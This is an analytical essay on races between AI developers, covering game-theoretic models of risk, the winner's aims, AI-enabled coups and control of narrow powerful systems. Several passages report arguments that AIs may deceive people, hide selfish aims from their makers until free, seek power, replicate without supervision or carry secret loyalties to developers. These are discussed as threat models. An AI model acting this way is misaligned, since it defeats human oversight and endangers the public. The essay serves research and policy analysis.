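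Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be when the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and estimates of them have errors of the same size. A member of a group of two should proceed only if their estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.

The group could also vote. The table compares these rules for a harmful initiative worth −1 and a good one worth +1.

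| Rule | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Four members, each following their own estimate | 50% | over 99% |
| Four members, each requiring an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| Five members, each following their own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| Five members, majority vote | 3% | 97% |

Both remedies prevent most of the mistakes and block few good initiatives. But discounting works well only if all the members do it. If only one of the four raises their threshold to 1, the harmful initiative still goes ahead 42 percent of the time. A careful developer can't avoid the curse by discounting its own judgement while its rivals carry on as before, and a vote doesn't help if the losers can ignore it.

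A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that conformity would also have stopped many valuable things, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The table understates this loss because it assumes that all members judge equally well, when a pioneer who knows more than the others would be outvoted. The objection is weaker when the risk is a catastrophe, since a developer can usually still release a system it wrongly held back, but can't undo a disaster.

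### Errors that developers share

These figures also depend on developers' errors being independent, which *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* lists among the conditions for the curse. Frontier developers read much of the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

Developers may also rely on similar AI models to assess danger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Models with the same architecture or provider tended to make more similar errors. The study used test questions and a résumé-screening task rather than risk assessments, so it shows only that developers who ask several models to assess a risk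 may get fewer independent opinions than they think.

Shared errors weaken the curse but make voting less reliable. If the five members' errors in the worked case have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds falls from 58 to 41 percent, but the chance that a majority is wrong rises from 3 to 11 percent. With perfect correlation, both chances are 16 percent, and consulting the others adds no information. The opinion of an outside assessor with different methods and data would then be more useful than another developer's.

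### When the most eager competitor sets the standard

Developers can also agree about the danger but differ in how much of it they will accept. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models players who each decide how loosely to restrict their own version of a technology. In AI, this might mean how much a system may do without human approval. A looser system is more powerful, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest system.

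If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player with looseness *x* wins with probability *x*ᵅ divided by the sum of *x*ᵅ over all players. The exponent α is the responsiveness of the contest. As with decisiveness earlier, the higher it is, the less luck matters. Each player's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 for losing the contest and π for winning it, where π can differ between players.

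A player with a π of 0.1 therefore values the prize at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Polborn illustrates a π of 0 with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, so his π was slightly above 0.

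If a player's system is more restricted than a rival's, loosening the restrictions a little raises the player's chance of winning. The probability of catastrophe stays the same, because the rival's looser system still determines it. The player therefore loosens its restrictions until they match the rival's. In every equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some want the prize far less than others.

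Whether that common level lasts depends on whether anyone gains by going beyond it. The player with the highest π has the most to gain. If that player is content to stay, so is everyone else, and no one else's preferences matter. With π now standing for this highest value, a small step beyond the common level doesn't pay if:

(*N* − 1)/*N*² × απ/(1 + π/*N*) ≤ survival elasticity

The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when looseness rises by 1 percent. If a 1 percent rise lowers that chance from 0.6 to 0.588, the elasticity is 2. When the left side is large, either because the prize is valuable or because the contest is responsive, the players keep loosening until going further is very dangerous.

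With a π of 0.1 and a responsiveness of 10, the left side is 0.24 for two players and 0.16 for five. Polborn turns this into a probability of catastrophe using an example in which the probability rises linearly with looseness. The last column shows the lowest probability that can last in that example.

| Players | Left side | Lowest lasting probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 19% |
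| 3 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 14% |

Polborn's calculation requires only that no player could gain by changing its restrictions slightly, which would give a probability of 14 percent for five players and 8 percent for ten. At those levels a player could still gain by loosening its restrictions a lot at once, so the table also requires that no player could gain from a large change. In both calculations the probability falls as more players join, but it falls less when large changes are considered. A single developer would take no risk, because it would win the prize anyway.

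The most eager player has a large effect on the lowest lasting probability. It would be about 5 percent if both players had a π of 0.02, but 19 percent if one of them had a π of 0.1 instead. Both players would then behave the same way and have the same chance of winning, so comparing their safety practices would not show either to be less careful. The selection effect defined at the start would be zero, even though one player's preferences had caused most of the risk.

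These are also the best cases. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player gains by being careful alone. The most eager player's preferences therefore determine how much restraint is possible, but the players may not achieve it. Polborn argues that they could if they moved one after another, because each could see what earlier players had done. But if the contest is responsive enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, even when every player thinks the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

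The claim that everyone ends up equally loose assumes that loosening is free. Polborn notes that if *x* is a costly investment, players who care much less about winning may stay behind. Cutting a safety test saves a developer money, so the original assumption fits that decision. Training a larger model costs a great deal, so less eager developers may well hold back. The most eager developer would still set the level of danger, but its conduct would visibly differ from that of the others.

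### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms expect to benefit from building artificial general intelligence when there are fewer than a critical number of them, but they keep racing above that number even though the expected value of succeeding is then negative.

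Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prize is worth 50, a catastrophe costs 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. Winning is then worth −10 on average (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100), and letting a rival win is worth −40. The firm would prefer that nobody built the technology, but if somebody is going to, it would rather do so itself.

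In this example, a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage the firm. If the harm rises from 100 to 1,000, winning is worth −370 and losing −400, so winning is still better by 30. Tan reaches a similar result in a model of two states, where the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out when a state compares moving first with waiting.

The cancellation holds only if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. If the firm's own project carried a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 1,000, winning would be worth −475, and the firm would do better to let its rival win. If it thought its own risk was 35 percent, winning would be worth about −318, and its reason to race would be much stronger than before. A firm's belief about who is safer can therefore matter more than the prize, and firms are likely to misjudge this in their own favour.

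Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances. According to the UChicago Harris article, such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private firms to take more care. In the example with a cost of 100, suppose a public project with a 5 percent risk will probably win if the firm does not. Losing to that project is worth −5 to the firm and winning is worth −10, so the firm no longer has a reason to race. This works only if the public project has a realistic chance of winning and the firm believes that it is safer.

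In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to the article, more resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because those firms can then move quickly and still take precautions. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

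### Fear of a rival that never stops

Two competitors with identical preferences can also take risks because each is unsure about the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. The more advanced firm's technology determines the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Developing further raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's.

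If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm would choose to stop if it thought its rival's technology would advance no further. At that point either firm can safely stop, because it knows the other will see this and want to stop too. In one example, the firms stop no later than 3.5 units of development, compared with 1 unit if getting ahead didn't affect their shares of the prize.

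If news of a stop arrives slowly, a firm that stops can lose a lot of ground before its rival responds. Racing until disaster can then become an equilibrium, even though both firms would prefer to stop together.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop. In their example, if the unit of time is a year, a race between the two leads to disaster after one year on average, and news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive. If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between about 9 and 17 percent, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Above about 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. A little trust is enough in this example because disaster comes so quickly. Two firms that are both willing to stop can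 therefore still race to disaster because each fears that the other will never stop.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help, because a firm that can quickly learn that its rival has stopped may wait for proof before stopping itself, and the rival may do the same. At some levels of trust, moderately faster monitoring removes the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only much faster monitoring restores a safe outcome.

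*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and later resume development, rather than having to stop forever. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of it. The paper compares two equilibria, one in which the firms race and one in which the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. Only the first is possible when the danger is low, only the second when it is high, and either can happen at intermediate levels. Hidden progress makes waiting harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. So two firms that care only about profit may restrain themselves without regulation, provided that the danger is large, they recognise it, and each can see what the other is doing.

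### Whether more competitors raise the risk

In the model Polborn wrote alone, the risk is highest with two competitors and falls as more join, but in his model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, every additional firm makes the race more dangerous. More teams also raised the risk in the cases shown earlier from Armstrong and colleagues' basic race.

A third paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), helps explain the difference. It models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. It would be 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four. These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the model is useful for understanding why the risk rises with the number of laboratories.

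| Model | What a catastrophe costs a competitor | What a new competitor adds | Effect of more competitors on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and colleagues | The same harm as everyone else | Another independent judgement | Rises |
| Polborn | A fixed loss, whatever its share of the prize | Another rival for the same prize | Highest with two, then falls, if the prize is worth no more than the catastrophe costs |
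| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A loss that also hits firms outside the race | A further division of the same resources | Rises |
| Gan | Its stake in the industry | Another laboratory with its own computing power | Rises in the reported cases |

Much depends on what competitors stand to lose. The left side of Polborn's condition can also be written as:

α × (*N* − 1)/*N* × π/(*N* + π)

The middle part rises with the number of players, because rivals together hold more of the prize, which leaves more for an ambitious player to take. The last part falls, because each player can expect a smaller share of the prize but would lose just as much in a catastrophe ("dead is dead", as Polborn puts it). If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the last part falls by more than the middle part rises, and adding players increases restraint. If the prize is worth ten times that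 loss, the left side rises from 4.2 for two players to 5.3 for five, and adding players makes restraint harder.

Gan assumes that a laboratory loses only its commercial stake in a catastrophe. As the number of laboratories grows, each one's expected share of the prize shrinks, so it has less to lose. This may describe a company that counts only its own profits, since it can't lose more than it is worth, but it poorly describes managers who expect that a catastrophe would kill them too. Whether more competition is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether developers base their decisions on company finances or on their leaders' survival.

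The effect of adding developers also depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's main case, the total danger at a given pace of research stays fixed, so as more laboratories join, each is responsible for a smaller share of it and has less reason to slow down. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, its incentive to speed up eventually weakens as others join, but the total risk in Gan's calculations still rises from one laboratory to five because there are more sources of danger. Polborn counts only the danger from the loosest system, so an extra developer that matches the rest adds none. That is reasonable if all the systems share a hidden flaw, but if each could fail in its own way, his result would understate the risk from having many developers.

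The models also differ in their assumptions about resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the firms, and a larger share of it goes to speed when there are more firms. A merger in their model therefore combines resources and leaves more for safety. The assumption of a fixed pool fits a period when developers compete for a limited supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers. It fits less well when a government adds to the total by starting a project with new money.

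Most of these results compare groups of similar competitors, so they don't settle whether a particular company should enter or leave. In Polborn's model, adding a third player with a π of 0.1 to two players with a π of 0.02 raises the lowest lasting probability of catastrophe from 5 to 18 percent. Adding a third player with a π of 0.02 to two with a π of 0.1 lowers it only from 19 to 18 percent. In these examples, keeping out one very eager competitor reduces the risk far more than bringing in a cautious one. A cautious entrant doesn't lessen the unilateralist's curse either, since it can't stop anyone else from going ahead. The case for a cautious public developer therefore depends on whether its rivals would find losing to it acceptable enough to slow down.

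## When the winner's aims matter

The formula for overall risk counts every outcome without a catastrophe as equally good. But a developer that avoids a catastrophe might share the benefits of its AI widely, keep nearly all of them, or use the AI to rule everyone else.

### The value of a win

Write *v*ᵢ for the value of what developer *i* does with its AI if there is no catastrophe. A value of 0 is as bad as a catastrophe, and 1 is the best use anyone could make of the system. Then:

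Value of developer *i* winning = (1 − *c*ᵢ) × *v*ᵢ

Expected value of the race = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ

In a hypothetical example, a careful but self-interested developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, and a careless altruist has a 40 percent chance. Without a catastrophe, a win by the first is worth 0.5 and a win by the second is worth 0.9. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the expected values are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The altruist's win has the higher expected value even though it is four times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

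The order reverses if the self-interested developer's value rises above 0.6, or if the altruist's probability of catastrophe rises above 50 percent. A tax or a binding promise to share profits might raise the self-interested developer's value that far without making the developer less selfish.

The two wins differ in value by only 0.09, because each developer's strength offsets its weakness. If the careful developer were also the altruistic one, its win would be worth 0.81 and its rival's 0.30. The field would be just as careful and altruistic on average, but the difference would be more than five times as large. How much it matters who wins therefore depends heavily on whether the more careful developers are also the more altruistic ones.

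### If nobody can control the system

A developer's aims shape the outcome only if its AI does what the developer wants. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that the control problem for advanced AI cannot be solved, and that developers can make their systems safer but never completely safe. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists loss of human control among the very likely results of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). It also rejects the AI companies' plan to use each generation of AI to align the next, which might seem to work at every step and still fail.

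If that is right, it makes little difference whether the winner means well. The table shows how much the winner's aims matter when the probability of catastrophe is the same whoever wins.

| Catastrophe probability | Self-interested winner (*v* = 0.5) | Altruistic winner (*v* = 0.9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
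| 99% | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.004 |

If the risk is 90 percent, replacing a self-interested winner with an altruistic one does no more good than cutting the self-interested winner's risk to 82 percent. If the risk is 10 percent, changing the winner's aims would do much more good than removing the risk entirely. People who expect advanced AI to be nearly uncontrollable therefore have good reason to put safety first.

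But that conclusion requires a high probability of catastrophe, and an argument that no system can be perfectly safe doesn't show that the probability is high. In the first row of the table, nobody has perfect control, yet the winner's aims still matter a great deal.

Aims can also affect whether a developer builds the system at all. If building it means losing control, the best choice is not to build it. A developer that cares about outsiders has more reason to stop than one that counts only its own losses, though it would still have to believe the warning that it would lose control.

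### If control brings power

As people get better at controlling AI, a few of them could do more with it without anyone else's help. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson discusses a paper he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power.

A coup normally needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that did these people's work would remove this obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors describe leaders who replace their staff with AI loyal only to them, and developers who supply an army with AI systems that are secretly loyal to the developers. Insiders at a project might also keep its best tools for hacking, persuasion or planning to themselves.

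Better methods of control make each of these easier, because a would-be dictator can do little with a system that nobody can steer. Progress on safety can therefore reduce the risk of an accident while making it matter more who wins.

A well-meaning winner could also do harm without seizing power. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) warns that when a few companies control development, they may build AGI around a narrow set of moral views that many of the people affected don't share.

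The worst cases involve people who enjoy cruelty or don't mind it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, use "malevolent" for people with very high levels of at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
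- psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt
- sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering

Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that obeyed him and the technology to copy his mind onto computers. Such a ruler might never die, and nobody could remove him.

The scale from 0 to 1 can't represent this outcome if it is worse than a catastrophe, which has a value of 0. Suppose a win by a sadistic ruler has a value of −1. If his project has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, its expected value is −0.9, and if it has a 40 percent chance, its expected value is −0.6. Greater care by his project makes the expected outcome worse, because he is more likely to get a working system.

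All this assumes that the winner can escape outside control. The head of a company normally answers to a board, the courts and a government, and while those checks hold, *v* depends on institutions as well as on the leader's character. Davidson and his co-authors recommend strengthening such checks, for example by auditing systems for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties. An advantage of these measures is that nobody has to judge in advance which leaders are trustworthy.

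### Who rises to lead

Selection for leadership could lower *v* even if every developer were equally careful. Althaus and Baumann cite studies suggesting that people with dark traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Such people often want power and fame more than others do, and some of their traits may help them get both. A narcissistic or psychopathic executive may be good at negotiating, motivating employees or winning public approval.

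This evidence has serious weaknesses. The personality of someone long dead is hard to assess, and historians may notice malevolence more readily in leaders who did great harm. Most diagnosed psychopaths have committed a crime or had severe personal problems, so they probably differ from psychopaths who succeed in public life. Althaus and Baumann themselves call the evidence that malevolent leaders cause wider problems, such as wars and corruption, "fairly weak". Studies of executives and politicians in general are a poor guide to the few people who run frontier developers.

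The will to lead does not always come with indifference to others. Althaus and Baumann name Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius among those who rose to power in rather autocratic systems and enacted relatively beneficial policies. The method of selection probably matters too. A lottery would produce leaders as malevolent as the average citizen, while fierce competition may favour the ruthless. Althaus and Baumann think democracies plausibly choose more trustworthy leaders. Founders of AI companies are not elected, so much depends on whether investors and employees look for the same qualities as voters.

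Some findings suggest that less altruistic people also tend to be less careful. Studies link psychopathy in particular to extreme risk-taking, and Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent leader of an AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

A widely used checklist for psychopathy separates cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt from impulsiveness, quick anger and lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann consider people who score high on the first group and low on the second probably the most dangerous. Such a person could run a careful project for terrible ends, so a good safety record is weak evidence of good intentions.

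It is less clear whether power also changes the people who hold it. Dark traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime and are partly genetic, which suggests that bad leaders often had them before they gained power. But people can still behave worse once nobody can punish them, even if their personalities stay the same. Many dictators also presented themselves as selfless, so some who seem to have been corrupted by power may just have stopped pretending.

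Leaders may come to see their own interests as everyone's. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) attributes the AI race partly to developers' tendency to see themselves as good and to believe what suits them. Success could strengthen a laboratory head's belief that AI is safest in his own hands, even if his personality stayed the same. To find out how often power changes people, researchers would have to follow the same individuals before and after they gain it, because comparing leaders with everyone else can't show whether power changed the leaders or they were already different.

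Althaus and Baumann would like tests of malevolence that nobody can cheat, used somewhat like the security clearances governments already require. A clever manipulator can lie on a questionnaire and charm the colleagues asked to assess him. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but using them this way would require substantial scientific progress. Any such test would also make errors, and a government could misuse it to brand its opponents as psychopaths. For now, it is safer to limit what any leader can do alone than to rely on choosing a good one.

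### The struggle for control

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that who controls AGI may matter less than how people handle the fight for control. Young compares developers to passengers who grab at a steering wheel and crash the car before it gets anywhere. A state that merely thinks its rival is ahead might attack the rival's project long before anyone has built AGI.

Young's formal model doesn't test this claim. In the model, a developer gains from its own capability, from shared knowledge and from shared security, and loses as its rivals become more capable. The payoffs include no term for a catastrophe or for what a winner does with its AI, so the model can't show which matters more.

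Young instead models when developers would cooperate, and concludes that they can if shared knowledge is valuable enough, checking compliance is cheap enough and the punishment for cheating is heavy enough. Even this result is doubtful, because the proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees all cheating, while in Young's model an audit of a cheating developer has a one-in-five chance of missing the cheating.

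The value formula gives a better test. In the earlier example, a win by the careless altruist is worth 0.54, and a win by the careful, self-interested developer is worth 0.45. Suppose the altruist's supporters could guarantee its win, but only through a struggle that might itself cause a disaster as bad as any other. The struggle is worthwhile only if the chance of that disaster is below about 17 percent, since 0.83 × 0.54 is about 0.45.

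If the rival were a careful tyrant with a value of 0.1, its win would be worth 0.09, and the struggle would be worthwhile at any risk below about 83 percent. Young's claim therefore holds when the contenders would do similar things with their AI, but not when one would be far worse than the other.

The contenders are poor judges of their rivals' aims. If the altruist's supporters mistake the self-interested developer for a tyrant, they will accept a risk of up to 83 percent when no more than 17 percent is justified. This is the practical danger of enmity in the race models, and developers' flattering views of themselves make it worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so treating a rival as a threat can help make it one.

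Young proposes a consortium whose members would share their models and announce large training runs in advance. Members would lose access within 72 hours of a confirmed breach of the rules. Full membership might require a fifth of the computing power of today's leading laboratories and 80 percent of the best performance on standard tests.

Such a consortium could ease the competition without anyone deciding who deserves to win. But it would also bring a few powerful organisations together and give every member, including any careless or malevolent one, the others' best work. The members' aims would therefore matter more, unless people outside the consortium could hold it to account.

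### When altruism is the danger

So far, altruism has always raised *v*. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that one kind of altruism, total utilitarianism, could lead AI companies to risk human extinction. Total utilitarianism is the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel.

Total utilitarians give no special weight to humans. If AIs could get more pleasure than people from the same resources, and could exist in far greater numbers, this view would favour giving nearly everything to AIs. The essay cites a compromise described by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which AIs with a huge capacity for wellbeing receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep the rest. AI Frontiers predicts that utilitarians who had to choose between AIs and humans would choose the AIs.

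If the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge, a utilitarian developer might still release AIs capable of taking over, because it thought the limits would permanently prevent a much better future. It could do this without wanting anyone to die, as long as it was willing to accept the risk that people would.

The evidence that such people run AI companies is weaker than the argument. Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that about 5 percent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

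These are one person's estimates for the whole industry. Someone can also think AI is morally superior without being a utilitarian. The essay cites marriages, a shared house and other ties between senior staff and the effective altruism movement, but these are better evidence of contact than of belief. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction.

The best reply is that total utilitarians themselves have strong reasons to protect human control for now. Nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything, or whether AIs that displaced humans would care about wellbeing. If people remain in charge, they can study these questions and still create great numbers of happy AIs later, but nobody can undo extinction. Utilitarians would also have to give up very little to leave room for humans, as the 99.99 percent compromise shows.

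AI Frontiers answers that nobody can control outcomes so precisely, and that utilitarians may fear that human control will become permanent. Much therefore depends on whether waiting would close off the better future. The most dangerous developer is one that is sure waiting would do so, and equally sure that its AIs have feelings and good values. Such certainty is dangerous in selfish people too, but an altruist may win support more easily.

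The essay also shows that people disagree about *v*, which is a problem for the value formula. A developer may give great weight to outsiders' interests, count AIs among the outsiders, and do things that most people would hate. If the public puts the careless altruist's value at 0.7 instead of 0.9, its win is worth 0.42, less than the 0.45 for its careful, self-interested rival. The two wins are worth the same if the public puts the altruist's value at 0.75.

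One remedy AI Frontiers recommends is Eigenism, a theory under which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. But a developer that applied this theory to its own friends, shareholders or country could do much of what people fear from a selfish winner.

The essay also suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block utilitarians' influence inside companies. That would give officials more power over AI just as companies stopped needing the staff who might have refused improper orders. Davidson and his co-authors worry about this combination.

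### The developer's aims and the AI's

A developer and the AI it builds can differ in how altruistic they are. An altruistic developer could build an obedient AI that someone worse later controls, and a selfish developer could sell an AI that refuses to harm people because customers and the law demand it. According to AI Frontiers, Davidson has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, partly because he thinks today's AIs are nice and ethical. He was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy. An AI that acts on its own values might limit the harm a bad winner could do if those values are good, but it would also be harder to correct if they are wrong.

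Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AIs would tend to become selfish whatever their developers wanted. He started from three conditions sufficient for natural selection: individuals vary, their descendants resemble them, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three. Companies and armies facing competition will adopt the most effective systems and give them more and more freedom, and Hendrycks expects those systems to deceive people and seek power. For example, an AI that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught.

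If he is right, an altruistic winner could soon lose its influence. Its well-behaved AIs would compete with ruthless ones, and the ruthless ones would spread.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the three conditions also hold for dogs. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when nobody is choosing, but people choose which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw. They therefore compare AI development to domestication. In their view, selection will favour selfish AIs only if developers, customers and regulators reward selfishness.

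Competition doesn't necessarily make an industry less safe. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers value safety and regulators insist on it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

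These comparisons are less reassuring for rare catastrophes. Airlines and regulators learned from many crashes, and each crash left most of the world unharmed. With AI, the first clear warning might be a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor or an aeroplane, and that its makers understand much less about how it works. To the second point, they reply that breeders shaped animals for centuries without understanding genetics, although they note that breeding experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous.

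A clever AI might also recognise what its makers were looking for and hide its selfishness until it was free. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of how AIs become selfish, but it does little to reassure a developer whose AI acquired bad aims in some other way. Boudry and Friederich accept that deception could still lead to catastrophe.

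They also say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AIs for their skill at killing. The comparison with domestication therefore makes the developer's aims more important, since whoever selects the AIs decides which traits survive.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power, selection could favour the selfish ones. The winner's altruism would then matter mainly through what the winner had already done to prevent its systems from escaping.

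## Why control of narrow but powerful systems affects who comes first

Before anyone builds transformative AI, some developers will have systems that are powerful in a single domain, such as hacking, biology or AI research. A narrow but powerful system may be a separate program, or one capability of a general model that the developer withholds from the public. Whoever holds such a system can use it to get ahead, so who holds it affects each developer's chance of building transformative AI first. Governments and developers can still decide who holds these systems, but it may be too late once someone has transformative AI.

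### What a holder can do

The most direct use of a narrow but powerful system is to speed up its holder's research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A developer could run 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

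A hacking system may do little for research, but its holder can use it against rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could tamper with a rival's training data, quietly degrade its training runs, or attack the cooling and power supply of its data centres. They think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A careful developer could use the same system to find such flaws in its own software before a less careful rival exploits them.

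Whoever controls a narrow but powerful system can also use it to cause harm directly. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a similar group with AI guidance could cause far more harm. The formula for overall risk leaves out such a disaster because it could happen before anyone finishes the race to powerful AI.

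These uses are hard to separate, because general models now have some of the most powerful narrow capabilities. Lawfare reports that OpenAI gives qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model. A developer that restricts access to such a model's hacking skills can still use the model for its own research.

### Allocating one tool

The three invented developers, A, B and C, have catastrophe probabilities of 5, 15 and 40 percent and relative speeds of 1, 1.25 and 1.5. Suppose a tool multiplies research speed by 1.5 and changes nothing else.

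| Who has the tool | A's chance of being first | B's chance | C's chance | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 22.3% |
| Only A | 35.3% | 29.4% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| Only B | 22.9% | 42.9% | 34.3% | 21.3% |
| Only C | 22.2% | 27.8% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| A and B | 30.8% | 38.5% | 30.8% | 19.6% |
| A and C | 30.0% | 25.0% | 45.0% | 23.3% |
| All three | 26.7% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 22.3% |

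Write *R* for the overall risk and *S* for the sum of all the speeds. If developer *i*'s speed rises by δ:

Change in overall risk = δ(*c*ᵢ − *R*) / (*S* + δ)

Speeding up a developer therefore lowers the overall risk whenever its own catastrophe probability is below the current overall risk. The risk is lower when A and B share the tool than when A has it alone because B, although more dangerous than A, is less dangerous than the field as a whole.

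The more powerful the tool, the more it matters who controls it. With a tool that made research ten times faster, the overall risk would be 10 percent if only A had it and 36 percent if only C did.

Giving the tool to all three leaves the risk unchanged only if they all gain equally from it. If C has the most computing power and the tool speeds up C by a factor of 1.8, B by 1.5 and A by 1.2, the risk rises to 24.6 percent.

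A could get the same odds by using a hacking tool to slow both its rivals by a third. This would delay transformative AI and leave more time for safety research, whereas faster research would bring transformative AI sooner.

If C steals the tool from A as soon as A has it, the risk is 23.3 percent, higher than if the tool had never existed. A having the tool lowers the expected risk only if the chance of this theft is below about 69 percent.

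The tool could also cause a disaster itself. If the chance of this happening in A's hands before the race ends is above about 2.6 percent, the risk cancels the benefit of A's better odds.

Letting whoever builds the tool keep it also affects the risk. If each developer's chance of building it first is proportional to its present speed, C is the most likely to get it, and the expected risk rises to 22.6 percent.

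### If the tool changes how developers behave

All these figures assume that each developer's carefulness stays fixed. A's exclusive use of the tool lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points, and a modest change in A's conduct could erase that benefit by raising A's catastrophe probability from 5 to 11 percent.

A might become less careful because it expects to lose its lead and wants to use it quickly. It might also let AI systems do research faster than its staff can check. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is likely if anyone starts fully automated AI research at full speed. Giving A exclusive use of the tool that makes research ten times faster lowers the overall risk only if the risk from A itself is below about 21 percent. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, A may easily exceed that limit.

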